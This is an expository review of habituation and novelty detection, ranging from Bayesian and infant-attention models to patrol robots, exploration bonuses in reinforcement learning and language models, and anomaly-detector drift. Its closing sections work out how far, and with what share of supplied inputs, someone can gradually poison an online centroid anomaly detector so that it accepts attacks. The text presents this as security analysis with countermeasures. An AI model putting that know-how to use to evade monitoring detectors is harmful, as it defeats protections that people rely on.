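The model in *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes an animal that has to judge whether a disturbance is dangerous. The animal cannot sense the true intensity of the disturbance, only a noisy signal of it. The intensity changes smoothly over time, so recent signals are better evidence about the present than old ones. From all the signals so far, the animal calculates an estimate x̂ of the current intensity and the uncertainty σ of that estimate, using Bayes' rule. Its response is the probability that the intensity exceeds a danger threshold ψ:

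y = Φ((x̂ − ψ)/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.5 when the estimate is at the threshold, and approaches 0 or 1 as the estimate moves away from the threshold or the uncertainty shrinks.

Gershman sets ψ to 0.5 and the variance of the noise to 0.3. Before any signal, the estimate is 0 and its uncertainty is 1. If identical signals then arrive so close together that the true intensity has no time to change, the formula gives these responses:

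| Signals so far | Weak signal (0.3) | Strong signal (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The estimate for the weak signal hardly changes after the first few repetitions, but its uncertainty falls from 0.48 after one signal to 0.12 after twenty. The response fades because the animal becomes more certain that the disturbance is harmless. Repeating the strong signal makes the animal more certain of danger, so its response grows. Biologists call this sensitisation. In Sokolov's theory, by contrast, any stimulus loses its effect once the animal can predict it.

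In this model, the number of repetitions needed to reach a given low response is roughly proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the signal's distance from the threshold. The response falls below 0.1 after 12 repetitions of a signal of 0.3, but a signal of 0.4, which is half as far from the threshold, takes 47. An animal with poor senses, or one facing a borderline threat, should therefore habituate slowly.

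Forgetting also makes sense under this model, because the intensity may change unobserved once the signals stop. The uncertainty therefore grows again and the response recovers. A length-scale λ sets how long an observation remains relevant. Gershman used λ = 1 for most simulations. With λ = 0.001, each signal contained almost no information about the next, and habituation disappeared. With λ = 100, the weak signal still lost its effect, but the spacing of the signals no longer mattered. A filter's memory should therefore last about as long as its surroundings stay the same.

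With one fixed set of parameters, the simulations reproduced nine of the ten hallmarks, all except long-term habituation. They also reproduced Davis's finding that animals trained with widely spaced sounds respond less on a later common test than animals trained with closely spaced ones. To explain stimulus specificity and dishabituation, the model treats stimuli as points in a space, where evidence about one stimulus also counts as weaker evidence about similar ones. A strong new stimulus therefore raises the estimated intensity of the familiar one, which restores part of the response to it. If this account is right, dishabituation should be stronger in animals whose habituation is more specific to the original stimulus.

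These matches are qualitative, because Gershman did not fit the model to measurements. The model also assumes smooth change. A hazard that appears abruptly, or at the same hour every day, would require a different assumption about how the past relates to the present.

### The information left in a weakened response

Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, asked how much a habituated response still reveals about the stimulus. In their model, a receptor switches on when a signal is strong enough. The active receptor produces readout molecules, which are the system's response. The readout molecules slowly produce storage molecules, which push the receptor back towards its off state.

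They measured the mutual information between the signal and the readout:

I = H(U) − H(U | signal)

H(U) is the uncertainty about the amount of readout U, and H(U | signal) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the signal's strength. The information is zero if the readout does not depend on the signal.

For many settings, the weaker, habituated response carried more information than the first one, and the gain was largest when habituation was moderate.

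The receptor's switching rates suggest why. At the settings Nicoletti and colleagues give for the peak, signals above about 1.2 usually switch the receptor on when there is no storage. The signals vary randomly around an average of 10, and 88% of them exceed 1.2, so an active receptor gives little information about the signal's strength. When 40% of the storage is active, this threshold rises to 7. About half of the signals exceed that, which makes an on-off receptor as informative as possible. When all the storage is active, the threshold is 16, and 80% of the signals leave the receptor off.

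Storage also uses energy. Nicoletti and colleagues looked for the settings that give the most information for the energy used under a constant signal. These settings lie in roughly the same region as the peak for repeated signals.

Nicoletti and colleagues compared the model with recordings from one five-day-old zebrafish larva that repeatedly saw a looming shape. They selected the 2,400 or so neurons, out of about 55,000 recorded, whose activity followed the stimulus most closely. Their activity declined with repetition much as the model's did. But the researchers had already set the model close to the information peak and matched its decline to the larva's, so the comparison shows only that a system near the peak can habituate like a larva, not that the larva's brain operates there.

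### When infants look away

Developmental psychologists use habituation to find out what infants can tell apart. They show an infant the same picture until the infant loses interest, then change the picture and see whether the infant looks longer.

*A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* (Raz, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats looking as a series of noisy samples. After each sample, the viewer compares the information expected from the next one with a constant that represents the information available elsewhere. The viewer tends to look away once the expected information falls below that constant.

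To test this, they showed an animated animal up to nine times to 103 infants aged seven to ten months, then measured how long each infant looked at the same animal or a new one. They also had 470 adults watch similar sequences and press a key to move on. In both groups, interest in the familiar animal declined steadily with exposure. The model fitted the infant data best with more perceptual noise than it used for adults. Noise therefore prolongs looking in this model, as it slows habituation in Gershman's.

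Reviewers of the first version, *A stimulus-computable rational model of habituation in infants and adults*, criticised it for not formally testing the model against rival theories. Raz and colleagues reply in the revised paper that the rival theories do not make numerical predictions. They did compare rules for looking away within their own model. A rule based on how much the viewer had learned from the last sample did about as well as one based on the expected value of the next sample, while a rule based on surprise did worse.

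Other experiments suggest that interest can rise before it falls. *The Goldilocks Effect*, by Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), reports that infants tend to look away from events that are either very predictable or very surprising. Karni, Mattar and colleagues, in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, explain such patterns by multiplying two quantities:

value of looking = gain × need

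Gain is how much the infant would learn by looking, and it falls with every look. Need is how often the infant expects to meet the thing again, and it rises with every encounter.

As a simplified example, suppose the infant starts by expecting six equally likely stimuli but keeps seeing the same one. After n encounters, the estimated probability of seeing it again is (n + 1)/(n + 6). If gain falls as 1/√(n + 1), the value of looking rises from 0.17 to 0.22 after four encounters and returns to 0.17 after 24. If gain falls as 1/(n + 1), the value declines from the start. Whether interest rises at first therefore depends on how quickly the infant learns.

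Karni and colleagues, who collected no new data, suggest that experiments often miss the initial rise because they use one long exposure instead of many separate encounters. But Raz and colleagues separated their exposures with a curtain that opened and closed, and they found no preference for the familiar animal at any exposure length.

None of these models supplies a value of τ for a patrol robot. They are designed to estimate danger, preserve information about a signal's strength, or learn about a picture. A patrol robot's alarm is meant for a person, so its ideal duration depends on how quickly that person can respond and how disruptive repeated alarms are. The tests of these models also did not count a robot's false alarms and misses. The idea of need may still be useful in design, since a robot will see a new cupboard on every lap but may never see a passing visitor again.

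### The Manchester filter that forgets

Marsland and colleagues gave their corridor robot a third time constant, which controls forgetting. At every reading, the 91 nodes outside the winner's neighbourhood recover with τ = 100. According to the recovery equation, a fully habituated node passes 0.4 again after 44 readings and reaches 0.95 after 280, the figure the paper gives for full recovery. The robot takes a reading every 10 cm, so it travels 4.4 and 28 metres in these times.

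Forgetting was meant to keep rare events novel. It also lets the robot train in a building where people occasionally walk past, because their traces fade from the model of normality.

Training with the office door open made the closed door novel again, while the open door became familiar over three learning runs. Marsland and colleagues then repeated the procedure with two corridors. After the robot had learned corridor A, they trained it in corridor B and tested it in A after each training run. Only a crack in A's wall and a doorway less deeply inset than those in B became novel again. A's walls stayed familiar because the plain walls of B had kept the nodes for them in use.

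What the filter forgets therefore depends on what else the robot sees. This is an advantage over erasing memories by age, because the robot keeps whatever the two places have in common. But the experiment had only one series of runs for the door and one for the corridors, and the results are plots of novelty along the route, without error rates.

The equation also makes it surprising that the robot learned the open door. A node that goes unused for a whole 10-metre run recovers from 0.05 to 0.67, so a feature that appears once per run should look fairly new every time. Perhaps the door's node was often a neighbour of the winning node. A node that is a neighbour for half of all readings settles at about 0.17, even if it never wins. If that is the explanation, how long the robot remembers a door depends partly on where the door's node lies in the grid.

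Forgetting in this filter depends on the number of readings, not on elapsed time. Nothing is forgotten while the robot is switched off, but if the robot waits in front of a blank wall with the filter running, the filter forgets everything except the wall. To keep a doorway familiar for a day, a designer would have to set τ according to how many readings the robot takes in a day.

### One new object after another

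The door experiment introduced a single change. Pitonakova and Bullock wanted to know whether a robot that keeps learning can report a series of changes. They again tested the Grow When Required network in their simulated room and corridor, with 100 runs per experiment.

The room had walls 4 metres long and a cross-shaped block in the middle, and the robot passed each corner in turn. In the corridor, it drove 10 metres between two rows of doors and then started again. Blue lights marked the walls, and red lights marked the corners of the doors. Green lights marked the boxes that appeared in the room and the doors that opened in the corridor.

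They tested the finely detailed specialist network, the coarser generalist, and the two designs whose nodes can take inputs of different lengths. The Rapid Growth network ignores numbers that a node cannot compare, and extends nodes as it trains them. The Balanced Growth network adds 1 to a node's distance for every missing or surplus number. A difference of one light therefore adds 3 to the distance, so the match cannot exceed 0.05, well below the insertion threshold of 0.2. As a result, the network tends to form separate nodes for views with different numbers of lights.

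| Network | Nodes, room | Nodes, corridor | Passes to learn room | Passes to learn corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 48.5 | 304.5 | 8 | 13 |
| Generalist | 17.5 | 70.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Rapid Growth | 13 | 46 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Balanced Growth | 23 | 77 | 3 | 6.5 |

The figures are medians. After 20 learning passes, four new objects appeared one after another, either on every pass (the quick task) or on every fifth pass (the slow task). The network kept learning throughout. Pitonakova and Bullock counted an object as reported if the novelty value reached 0.9 near it.

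In the room, the networks reported the first box in about 90% of runs. By the fourth box in the slow task, the specialist's rate had fallen to about 30% and the generalist's to about 45%. Each box had the same green lights, and the robot approached every corner from a similar angle, so the later boxes looked like the first. The first box was also easy to detect because the robot had never seen green before. In the corridor, the lights around each door differed more, and the problem was less common.

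Whether these later failures are misses depends on the task. A guard needs to know about the fourth box, but a robot looking for new kinds of object has no reason to report it. Forgetting would not have helped much, because the robot kept driving past the earlier boxes, which kept their nodes familiar.

The networks also differed in how long they kept reporting an object. In the quick task in the room, the Balanced Growth network reported a new box about 95% of the time at the first encounter and about 45% at the second. The generalist and Rapid Growth networks usually stopped reporting it after fewer encounters. Pitonakova and Bullock note that a surveillance robot may need to report an intruder at every encounter, while a robot in a place that changes often should report each change once and then treat it as normal.

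All four networks used τ = 3.33, so a smaller τ is not the main reason for these differences. A node that has won once already has a novelty value of about 0.7, below the 0.9 required for a report, so any later report must come from a node that has hardly been active, such as one just added. How soon the network stops reporting novelty therefore depends mostly on how soon it stops adding nodes for the object.

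False alarms made up less than 10% of all reports in every network, though the share would be higher in a place where new objects appear less often.

### Objects that disappear

In another series of tests, the robot first learned an environment that contained all four boxes or open doors, which then disappeared one at a time. The networks ranked differently in these tests. The Rapid Growth network, which was the smallest and learned fastest, reported only about 15–25% of the disappearances. The generalist and Balanced Growth networks usually reported 40–60%, and none of the three did better than the specialist.

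A network that groups many views together matches the newly exposed wall to walls it has already learned. The specialist stores small details in separate nodes, so it is more likely to detect an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar lights. In the room, the specialist was 30 to 40 percentage points better at reporting boxes that disappeared than boxes that appeared, because the boxes looked the same but the stretches of wall behind them differed.

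Like the Manchester filter, these networks do not store where an object belongs. Pitonakova and Bullock therefore added the robot's x and y coordinates, scaled to between −1 and 1, to the networks' input. All four networks then reported every new box in the room. They also reported significantly more disappearances, without a significant change in false alarms or in the number of encounters needed to learn an object. Two corners of the room can differ by almost 2 in a single coordinate, which by itself reduces the match to about 0.14, so a box in a new corner no longer matches the box in the old one.

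The coordinates in the simulation were exact, however, and Pitonakova and Bullock leave the effect of errors in them to future work. A real robot that misjudges its position might mistake familiar walls for new ones. Coordinates would also make it harder to apply what the robot has learned in one place to another. The Manchester robot recognised most of corridor B because its filter received no information about location. With location in the input, a plain wall could count as new because the robot had not been there before.

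### Speed and sensor noise

The simulated robot learned at every time step, so its driving speed affected how much it learned from each place. At low speed, successive inputs were very similar, and the network adjusted its nodes so closely to the current view that they lost what they had learned before. All the networks then needed more passes to learn their surroundings, but the Rapid Growth network was affected least.

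In the corridor, most networks became slightly worse at detecting open doors when the robot moved at 40 cm per second (twice its usual speed) or faster, because it got fewer readings of the green lights. The generalist still detected at least 90% of open doors at 60 cm per second. In the room, speed made almost no difference to detection. A designer who sets the rate of habituation per reading should therefore also fix the distance between readings, as the Manchester group did.

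For the tests with random errors in the light readings, Pitonakova and Bullock doubled the learning period to 40 passes. All the networks still reported the new box in more than 90% of runs. In the corridor, they reported the open door in about 70% of runs or more once the errors had a standard deviation of at least 0.01. These rates overstate the specialist's ability to detect novelty because it raised so many false alarms under strong noise, and a detector that flags every reading will also flag every new object.

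### Robustness against fidelity

Pitonakova and Bullock conclude that a novelty detector has to trade robustness against fidelity. Noise, speed and the choice of settings have little effect on the performance of a robust network, which lets each node represent many different views. A network with high fidelity registers small differences between views, which requires many specialised nodes. The Rapid Growth network was the most robust, and the specialist network had the highest fidelity when objects disappeared. The Balanced Growth network did best across all the tests, but no network reached the 90% target in every environment and task.

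The trade-off is not limited to growing networks. In Vieira Neto and Nehmzow's camera experiments, both filters had their lowest arena scores when a grey box replaced a ball the robot had already learned.

Changing τ does not remove this trade-off. If a new box activates a node that already represents another box, slower habituation keeps that node's value high for longer, so the filter reports the new box more often but also repeats its alarms for the old one. To report only the new box, the network must distinguish the two boxes by appearance or location.

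Pitonakova and Bullock suggest growing specialist and generalist nodes in the same network, or running several networks and choosing between their outputs. They also propose that the network should not learn rare outliers. The robot would then keep flagging a rare intruder without having to forget anything else, but it would also keep flagging harmless objects that it seldom meets.

Another proposal, taken from earlier work, is to raise an alarm only if the detector has flagged at least N inputs within T seconds. This would remove false alarms caused by a single noisy reading, but it limits how fast the filter may habituate. With τ = 3.33 and a threshold of 0.9, a node can flag only one reading before its value falls below the threshold, so even N = 2 requires a second node that has not yet habituated. With a threshold of 0.4, the same node can flag four readings in a row. The designer therefore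 has to choose N, the alarm threshold and τ together.

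## Fading novelty as a reward for exploration

A novelty signal can steer the agent instead of alerting a person. The light-seeking robot turned towards new lights because its designers programmed it to. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. If novelty is part of the reward, the agent learns which actions lead to unfamiliar things. As those things become familiar, the reward fades, and other actions then bring more reward.

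This helps when the task itself rarely gives a reward. A robot that is rewarded only at the exit of a maze learns nothing until it reaches the exit by chance. Designers therefore add an exploration bonus:

total reward = e + βi

Here e is the reward from the task, i is the bonus and β sets its weight.

### Robots and game characters that seek novelty

Developmental roboticists, who take ideas from the way infants learn, used habituation early on to reward exploration. In Meng and Lee's *Novelty and Habituation* (2005), a robot driven by novelty explored the space around it and learned to coordinate its movements with what it sensed. Marshall, Blank and Meeden proposed a robot with two competing pressures, one to predict its surroundings accurately and one to seek out novelty.

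Kathryn Merrick and her colleague Maher turned the Manchester group's habituating map into a reward for characters in online games. Merrick (2008), in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, describes how the program works:

1. It subtracts the previous state of the game from the current one. The difference is an event.
2. The map matches the event to a node, and Stanley's equation gives the event's novelty.
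3. A hump-shaped function called the Wundt curve converts novelty into interest, which is the reward.

Interest is highest at moderate novelty. Very new events earn a low reward because players cause many random events in a game, and a character can learn little from them. *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* applies the same idea to a virtual meeting room, where interest determines which human actions the room learns from. *Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses self-organising maps again, this time to generate bonuses for deep reinforcement learning.

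In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) tested four rewards on a crab-like Lego robot with two motors and a tilt sensor. The rewards were novelty from Stanley's equation, interest, competence (based on the robot's learning error) and random numbers. Each reward was tested in five runs of about half an hour. Novelty, interest and competence all produced significantly more repeated movement patterns than random rewards did, and did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the patterns were simple, such as raising and lowering the legs, and the robot did not learn to walk in any run.

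In one variant, the robot never moved. The reward for its starting posture had faded to a small positive number, but its estimate for every untried posture was zero, so staying still always had the highest estimate. Merrick solved this by making the reward for very familiar things negative.

### Counting visits

The simplest record of familiarity is a count. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use the bonus

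β/√n

where n is how often the agent has taken a given action in a given state. The average of n random outcomes typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus reflects how wrong the agent's estimate may still be. Strehl and Littman proved that an agent with this bonus will, with high probability, act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

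The table compares this bonus (with β = 1) with the value of a habituating connection at the Manchester settings, assuming no recovery between visits:

| Visit | Count-based bonus | Habituating connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The count-based bonus and the connection's value are almost equal for the first three visits, but then the connection's value fades much faster. Over 100 visits, the count-based bonuses add up to 18.6. The connection's values add up to only 3.5 after subtracting from each the constant remainder of 0.048, which an agent would get everywhere.

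The slower decline matters when outcomes depend on chance. A door that opens on one visit in ten has a 35% chance of staying shut for the first ten visits. By then, a habituating agent has little reason to try again. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal learning. A habituating bonus without recovery declines exponentially, which is eventually faster than 1/n, so it cannot offer that guarantee.

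The guarantee assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. If a locked door may later be unlocked, a habituating connection that recovers gives the agent a reason to go back, which a count can't do because it never falls.

### Pseudo-counts for states that never repeat

Counts are of little use when the input is a camera image or a game screen, because almost every image occurs only once. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a model that estimates how probable each image is. Let ρ be the model's probability for an image before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability after learning from it once. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the count for that image and n the total. Solving for N gives

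N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if an image's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, its pseudo-count is 2. The probability of an unfamiliar image rises a lot relative to its earlier value, so its pseudo-count is near zero. An image that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if it has never occurred before.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to get past many traps before it scores, their agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

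The model's learning rate has to fall over time, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes. If the rate is fixed at 0.01, each probability moves 1% of the way towards the latest observation, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of N = 99ρ. This can never exceed 99, so the bonus never falls below about 0.1, however often the image returns.

### Random network distillation

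Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid estimating probabilities altogether. Their method uses two neural networks, a target and a predictor:

1. The program gives the target network random weights and never changes them.
2. It scales each observation x and passes it to both networks. The target outputs a list of numbers f(x), and the predictor outputs its own list g(x).
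3. The bonus is the squared distance between the lists, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖², scaled to keep its size consistent during training.
4. The program adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce this error on the observations the agent has collected.

The target's output serves only to give the predictor something to learn. A network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new pictures of it. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every input, which would remove the bonus everywhere, but this did not happen in the test.

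The table shows average final scores on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. The agent in the third column got a bonus for errors in predicting features of the next screen:

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
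| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The better bonus may not account for all of the improvement, because most of the experiments used nearly 2 billion frames, while Bellemare and colleagues had used at most 100 million. The agent rarely finished the level, because the last two doors require keys that it had already used on easier doors.

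Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them.

The designer chooses how fast a habituating connection fades, but in random network distillation, the bonus fades at a rate that depends on how the predictor learns, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method needs a suitable random target, and that the bonus eventually disappears as the predictor learns to generalise.

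### Bonuses for language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems can settle on a few kinds of answer too early. Researchers have adapted exploration bonuses to prevent this, but simply counting how often each answer has appeared does not work, because two long answers are rarely identical. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead uses the language model's own internal activity to measure how much an answer differs from earlier ones. It also rejects random network distillation, because the extra networks complicate training.

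The bonus is called elliptical. Its standard form is √(hᵀΛ⁻¹h), where h is a vector representing the answer and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of hhᵀ over earlier answers. If h is a unit vector and the same answer keeps returning, the bonus falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.58 and then 0.5, exactly as a count-based bonus would. An answer that shares only some features with earlier ones loses only part of its bonus.

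*Count Counts* (2025) adapts count-based bonuses to reasoning and corrects a common mistake in adding uncertainty over many steps. If an answer has 100 independent steps, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 100, so the standard deviation is 10. Adding the standard deviations of the steps instead gives 100, ten times too much. The method also gives no bonus for irrelevant novelty, such as program code in a mathematics task where the model cannot run code.

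*CDE* (2025) gives the model a larger bonus when it assigns its own answer a lower probability. Improbable answers are often bad, so the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Without a cap, the model could get more reward for improbable answers than for correct ones.

### Noise that stays new

Some agents that earn a bonus for prediction errors get stuck in front of anything random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static. Suppose an agent predicts a coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, no matter how many tosses it has seen. If everything else is predictable, the agent eventually gets its highest bonus from watching the coin.

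This happened to the agent in Montezuma's Revenge that got a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

Random network distillation removes this source of error because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. Both rooms, or both sides of the coin, soon become familiar. But a television that shows a different picture every time keeps producing new inputs. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a maze contained a number that changed at random at every step. An agent with random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned by pursuing goals. The effect on the task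 was smaller, with success rates falling by about 11% for the first agent and 8% for the second.

Researchers have tried three main ways to make a bonus ignore noise:

- **Controllable features.** The Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts only those features of the next observation that the agent's actions affect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a noise filter, but it fails if the agent can switch the noise on itself.
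- **Disagreement.** Several networks predict the next state, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions. They disagree when they lack data, but after enough coin tosses they all predict 0.5.
- **Learning progress.** The bonus is the reduction in prediction error since the last update. For the coin, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the bonus is zero.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared these approaches in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the share each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

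| Source of the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Errors on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage, but its lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain because each figure is an average of five runs and the results for learning progress had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Disagreement did better without noise.

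*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) improves the disagreement bonus for agents that plan about 15 steps ahead. An ordinary disagreement bonus can reward every step of a plan for exploring the same gap in the agent's knowledge. The method subtracts the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for, much as Kohonen's filter subtracts familiar patterns.

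They tested it in three grid-world tasks where some of the agent's actions triggered noise. The noise left random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module with almost no successes, while the ordinary and improved disagreement bonuses kept working. A third disagreement bonus, multiplied by a measure of novelty within the episode, also failed. Noise did less damage in a button puzzle, where random network distillation kept most of its coverage.

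Whether habituation helps against noise depends on how the memory groups the noisy inputs. Suppose each of the corridor robot's 16 sonar readings is a random number between 0 and 1. In a growing network, a node with every value at 0.5 would typically match such an input at about 0.32. With an insertion threshold of 0.2, this one node could represent nearly all the noise, and the noise's novelty would fade as usual. But the network would not add a node for an open door either. With a threshold of 0.7, covering all possible inputs would take more than 60 million nodes, so the noise would stay new for as long as the robot ran.

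A fixed map would also habituate to the noise, but the noise could saturate it. The Wundt curve instead gives a low reward to noise that remains completely new, but it also gives a low reward to a door the robot has never seen.

Merrick's Lego robot had noisy sensors, yet novelty worked at least as well as interest as a reward. Merrick's explanation is that random readings do not recur consistently enough for the robot to learn actions that produce them. This is plausible for sensor noise, which can occur anywhere, but the study had no noise-free condition for comparison. By contrast, an agent could learn to press the button on a television remote, because the button is always in the same place and every press brings a new picture and therefore a new reward.

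## When an agent gets used to something dangerous

An agent that habituates can stop responding to a danger too soon. Smart and colleagues use the term habituation only for inconsequential stimuli, but Stanley's equation doesn't represent consequences, so a connection weakens as fast for a gas leak as for a wall.

A habituating detector can fail to flag a hazard because the hazard is always present, because it grows too slowly, or because someone supplies inputs that habituate the detector to it.

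### A hazard that persists

Suppose a patrol robot with a gas sensor stops beside a leaking valve. With the Manchester settings and an alarm threshold of 0.4, the filter flags only the first four readings. Forgetting does not help, because the connection recovers only while the gas is absent, so the filter could not raise the alarm again until the leak had stopped.

If the robot drives on, a filter that forgets may flag the leak again on the next lap. But the Manchester filter does not store positions, so a similar leak elsewhere on the route would keep the same node habituated. The filter is therefore less likely to flag any leak in a building that has many of them.

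A frozen detector avoids this problem only if the leak began after training. If the valve was already leaking during training, the detector's model of normality includes the gas.

A designer can separate the alarm from the novelty value by keeping the alarm on until a person clears it. The filter may then habituate without hiding the hazard. However, someone has to clear the false alarms too.

### Change that is too slow to flag

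The effect of gradual change is easiest to calculate for a detector that stores a single centre c. It accepts an input x if x is within a radius r of the centre, and flags it otherwise. After accepting an input, the program moves the centre towards it:

c ← c + η(x − c)

Suppose the gas concentration rises by v with every reading. The centre falls behind until each update also moves it by v, which happens when the input is v/η away. The detector therefore never flags a steady change if

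v ≤ ηr

With η = 0.01 and r = 1, a reading that rises by 0.005 each time stays at most 0.5 from the centre. After 10,000 readings, it has moved 50 radii without triggering an alarm.

Lowering the learning rate lets the detector flag slower changes, but the detector will then also flag harmless changes of the same speed. The learning rate can separate dangerous changes from harmless ones only if the dangerous ones are faster, and corrosion in a pipe, for example, may well be slower than seasonal changes.

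Detectors with many prototypes have the same weakness. In the Grow When Required network, a fully habituated node moves 1.4% of the way towards each input. With an insertion threshold of 0.9, it can follow a change of up to about 0.0015 per reading without the network adding a new node. The Manchester map moves its prototypes 25% of the way and has no distance limit, so the novelty value stays low as long as the same node keeps winning.

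### Linear and logarithmic drift

The same update rule limits how far the centre can move. An accepted input is at most r from the centre, so it moves the centre by at most ηr. After i accepted inputs, the centre has moved by at most iηr.

If the program instead averages all past inputs, each new one counts for less. Suppose the detector starts with n training inputs. The first new input then has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i inputs, the drift in radii is at most

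1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The table compares the two limits for n = 100 and η = 1/100:

| Accepted inputs | Constant learning rate | Average of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 radius | 0.69 radii |
| 500 | 5 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.62 |

Moving the centre by 10 radii takes at least 1,000 inputs at the constant rate, but about 2.2 million if the program averages everything.

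Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived both limits for detectors that protect computer networks. Nelson and Joseph had already found the slow growth under averaging in 2006. Kloft and Laskov showed that this slow growth disappears once the detector has a finite memory, which it needs in order to follow changes in ordinary traffic. If the detector makes room for each new input by deleting the oldest stored input, or a random one, the drift can be linear. In their simulations, the drift was also linear when the detector deleted the stored input most similar to the new one, and it was faster for inputs with more dimensions. They had expected this rule to resist drift better because it keeps the memory varied.

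These are worst cases in which every input pushes the centre in the same direction. Ordinary sensor noise pushes it in all directions, so most of the effect cancels out.

### When someone else supplies some of the inputs

A person who wants a detector to accept something seldom controls everything it receives. Suppose they supply a share ν of the inputs, and the rest still scatter around the original centre. If the centre has moved by D radii, a manipulated input can push it outwards by up to η radii, while an ordinary input pulls it back by ηD on average. The two effects balance when νη = (1 − ν)ηD, so the average drift cannot exceed

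D = ν/(1 − ν)

The learning rate cancels out of this limit and affects only how soon the centre approaches it. The limit is 0.05 radii if the manipulation accounts for 5% of the inputs and a whole radius if it accounts for half, however long the manipulation lasts.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of known attack. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so a manipulator would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula put the threshold at 15.2%, and in simulation manipulation failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

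The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting ordinary inputs. If the centre moves so far that the detector begins to reject them, these inputs no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on the false alarm rate, set at 0.5% in their experiments. If the rate exceeds this limit, the program restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and suspends learning. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest holding new inputs back for a period such as 24 hours before learning from them, which delays the detector's adaptation to harmless changes by the same period.

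The limit of ν/(1 − ν) does not protect against a natural hazard that shifts every reading, because no ordinary inputs remain to pull the centre back.

### The network-traffic study

An influential early demonstration used a detector based on principal component analysis to monitor traffic on Abilene, an American backbone network. Each measurement consisted of 54 numbers, one per link. The detector learned the four main directions in which normal traffic varied and flagged any measurement with a large component outside them. Its operators were assumed to retrain it every week, after removing the measurements it had flagged.

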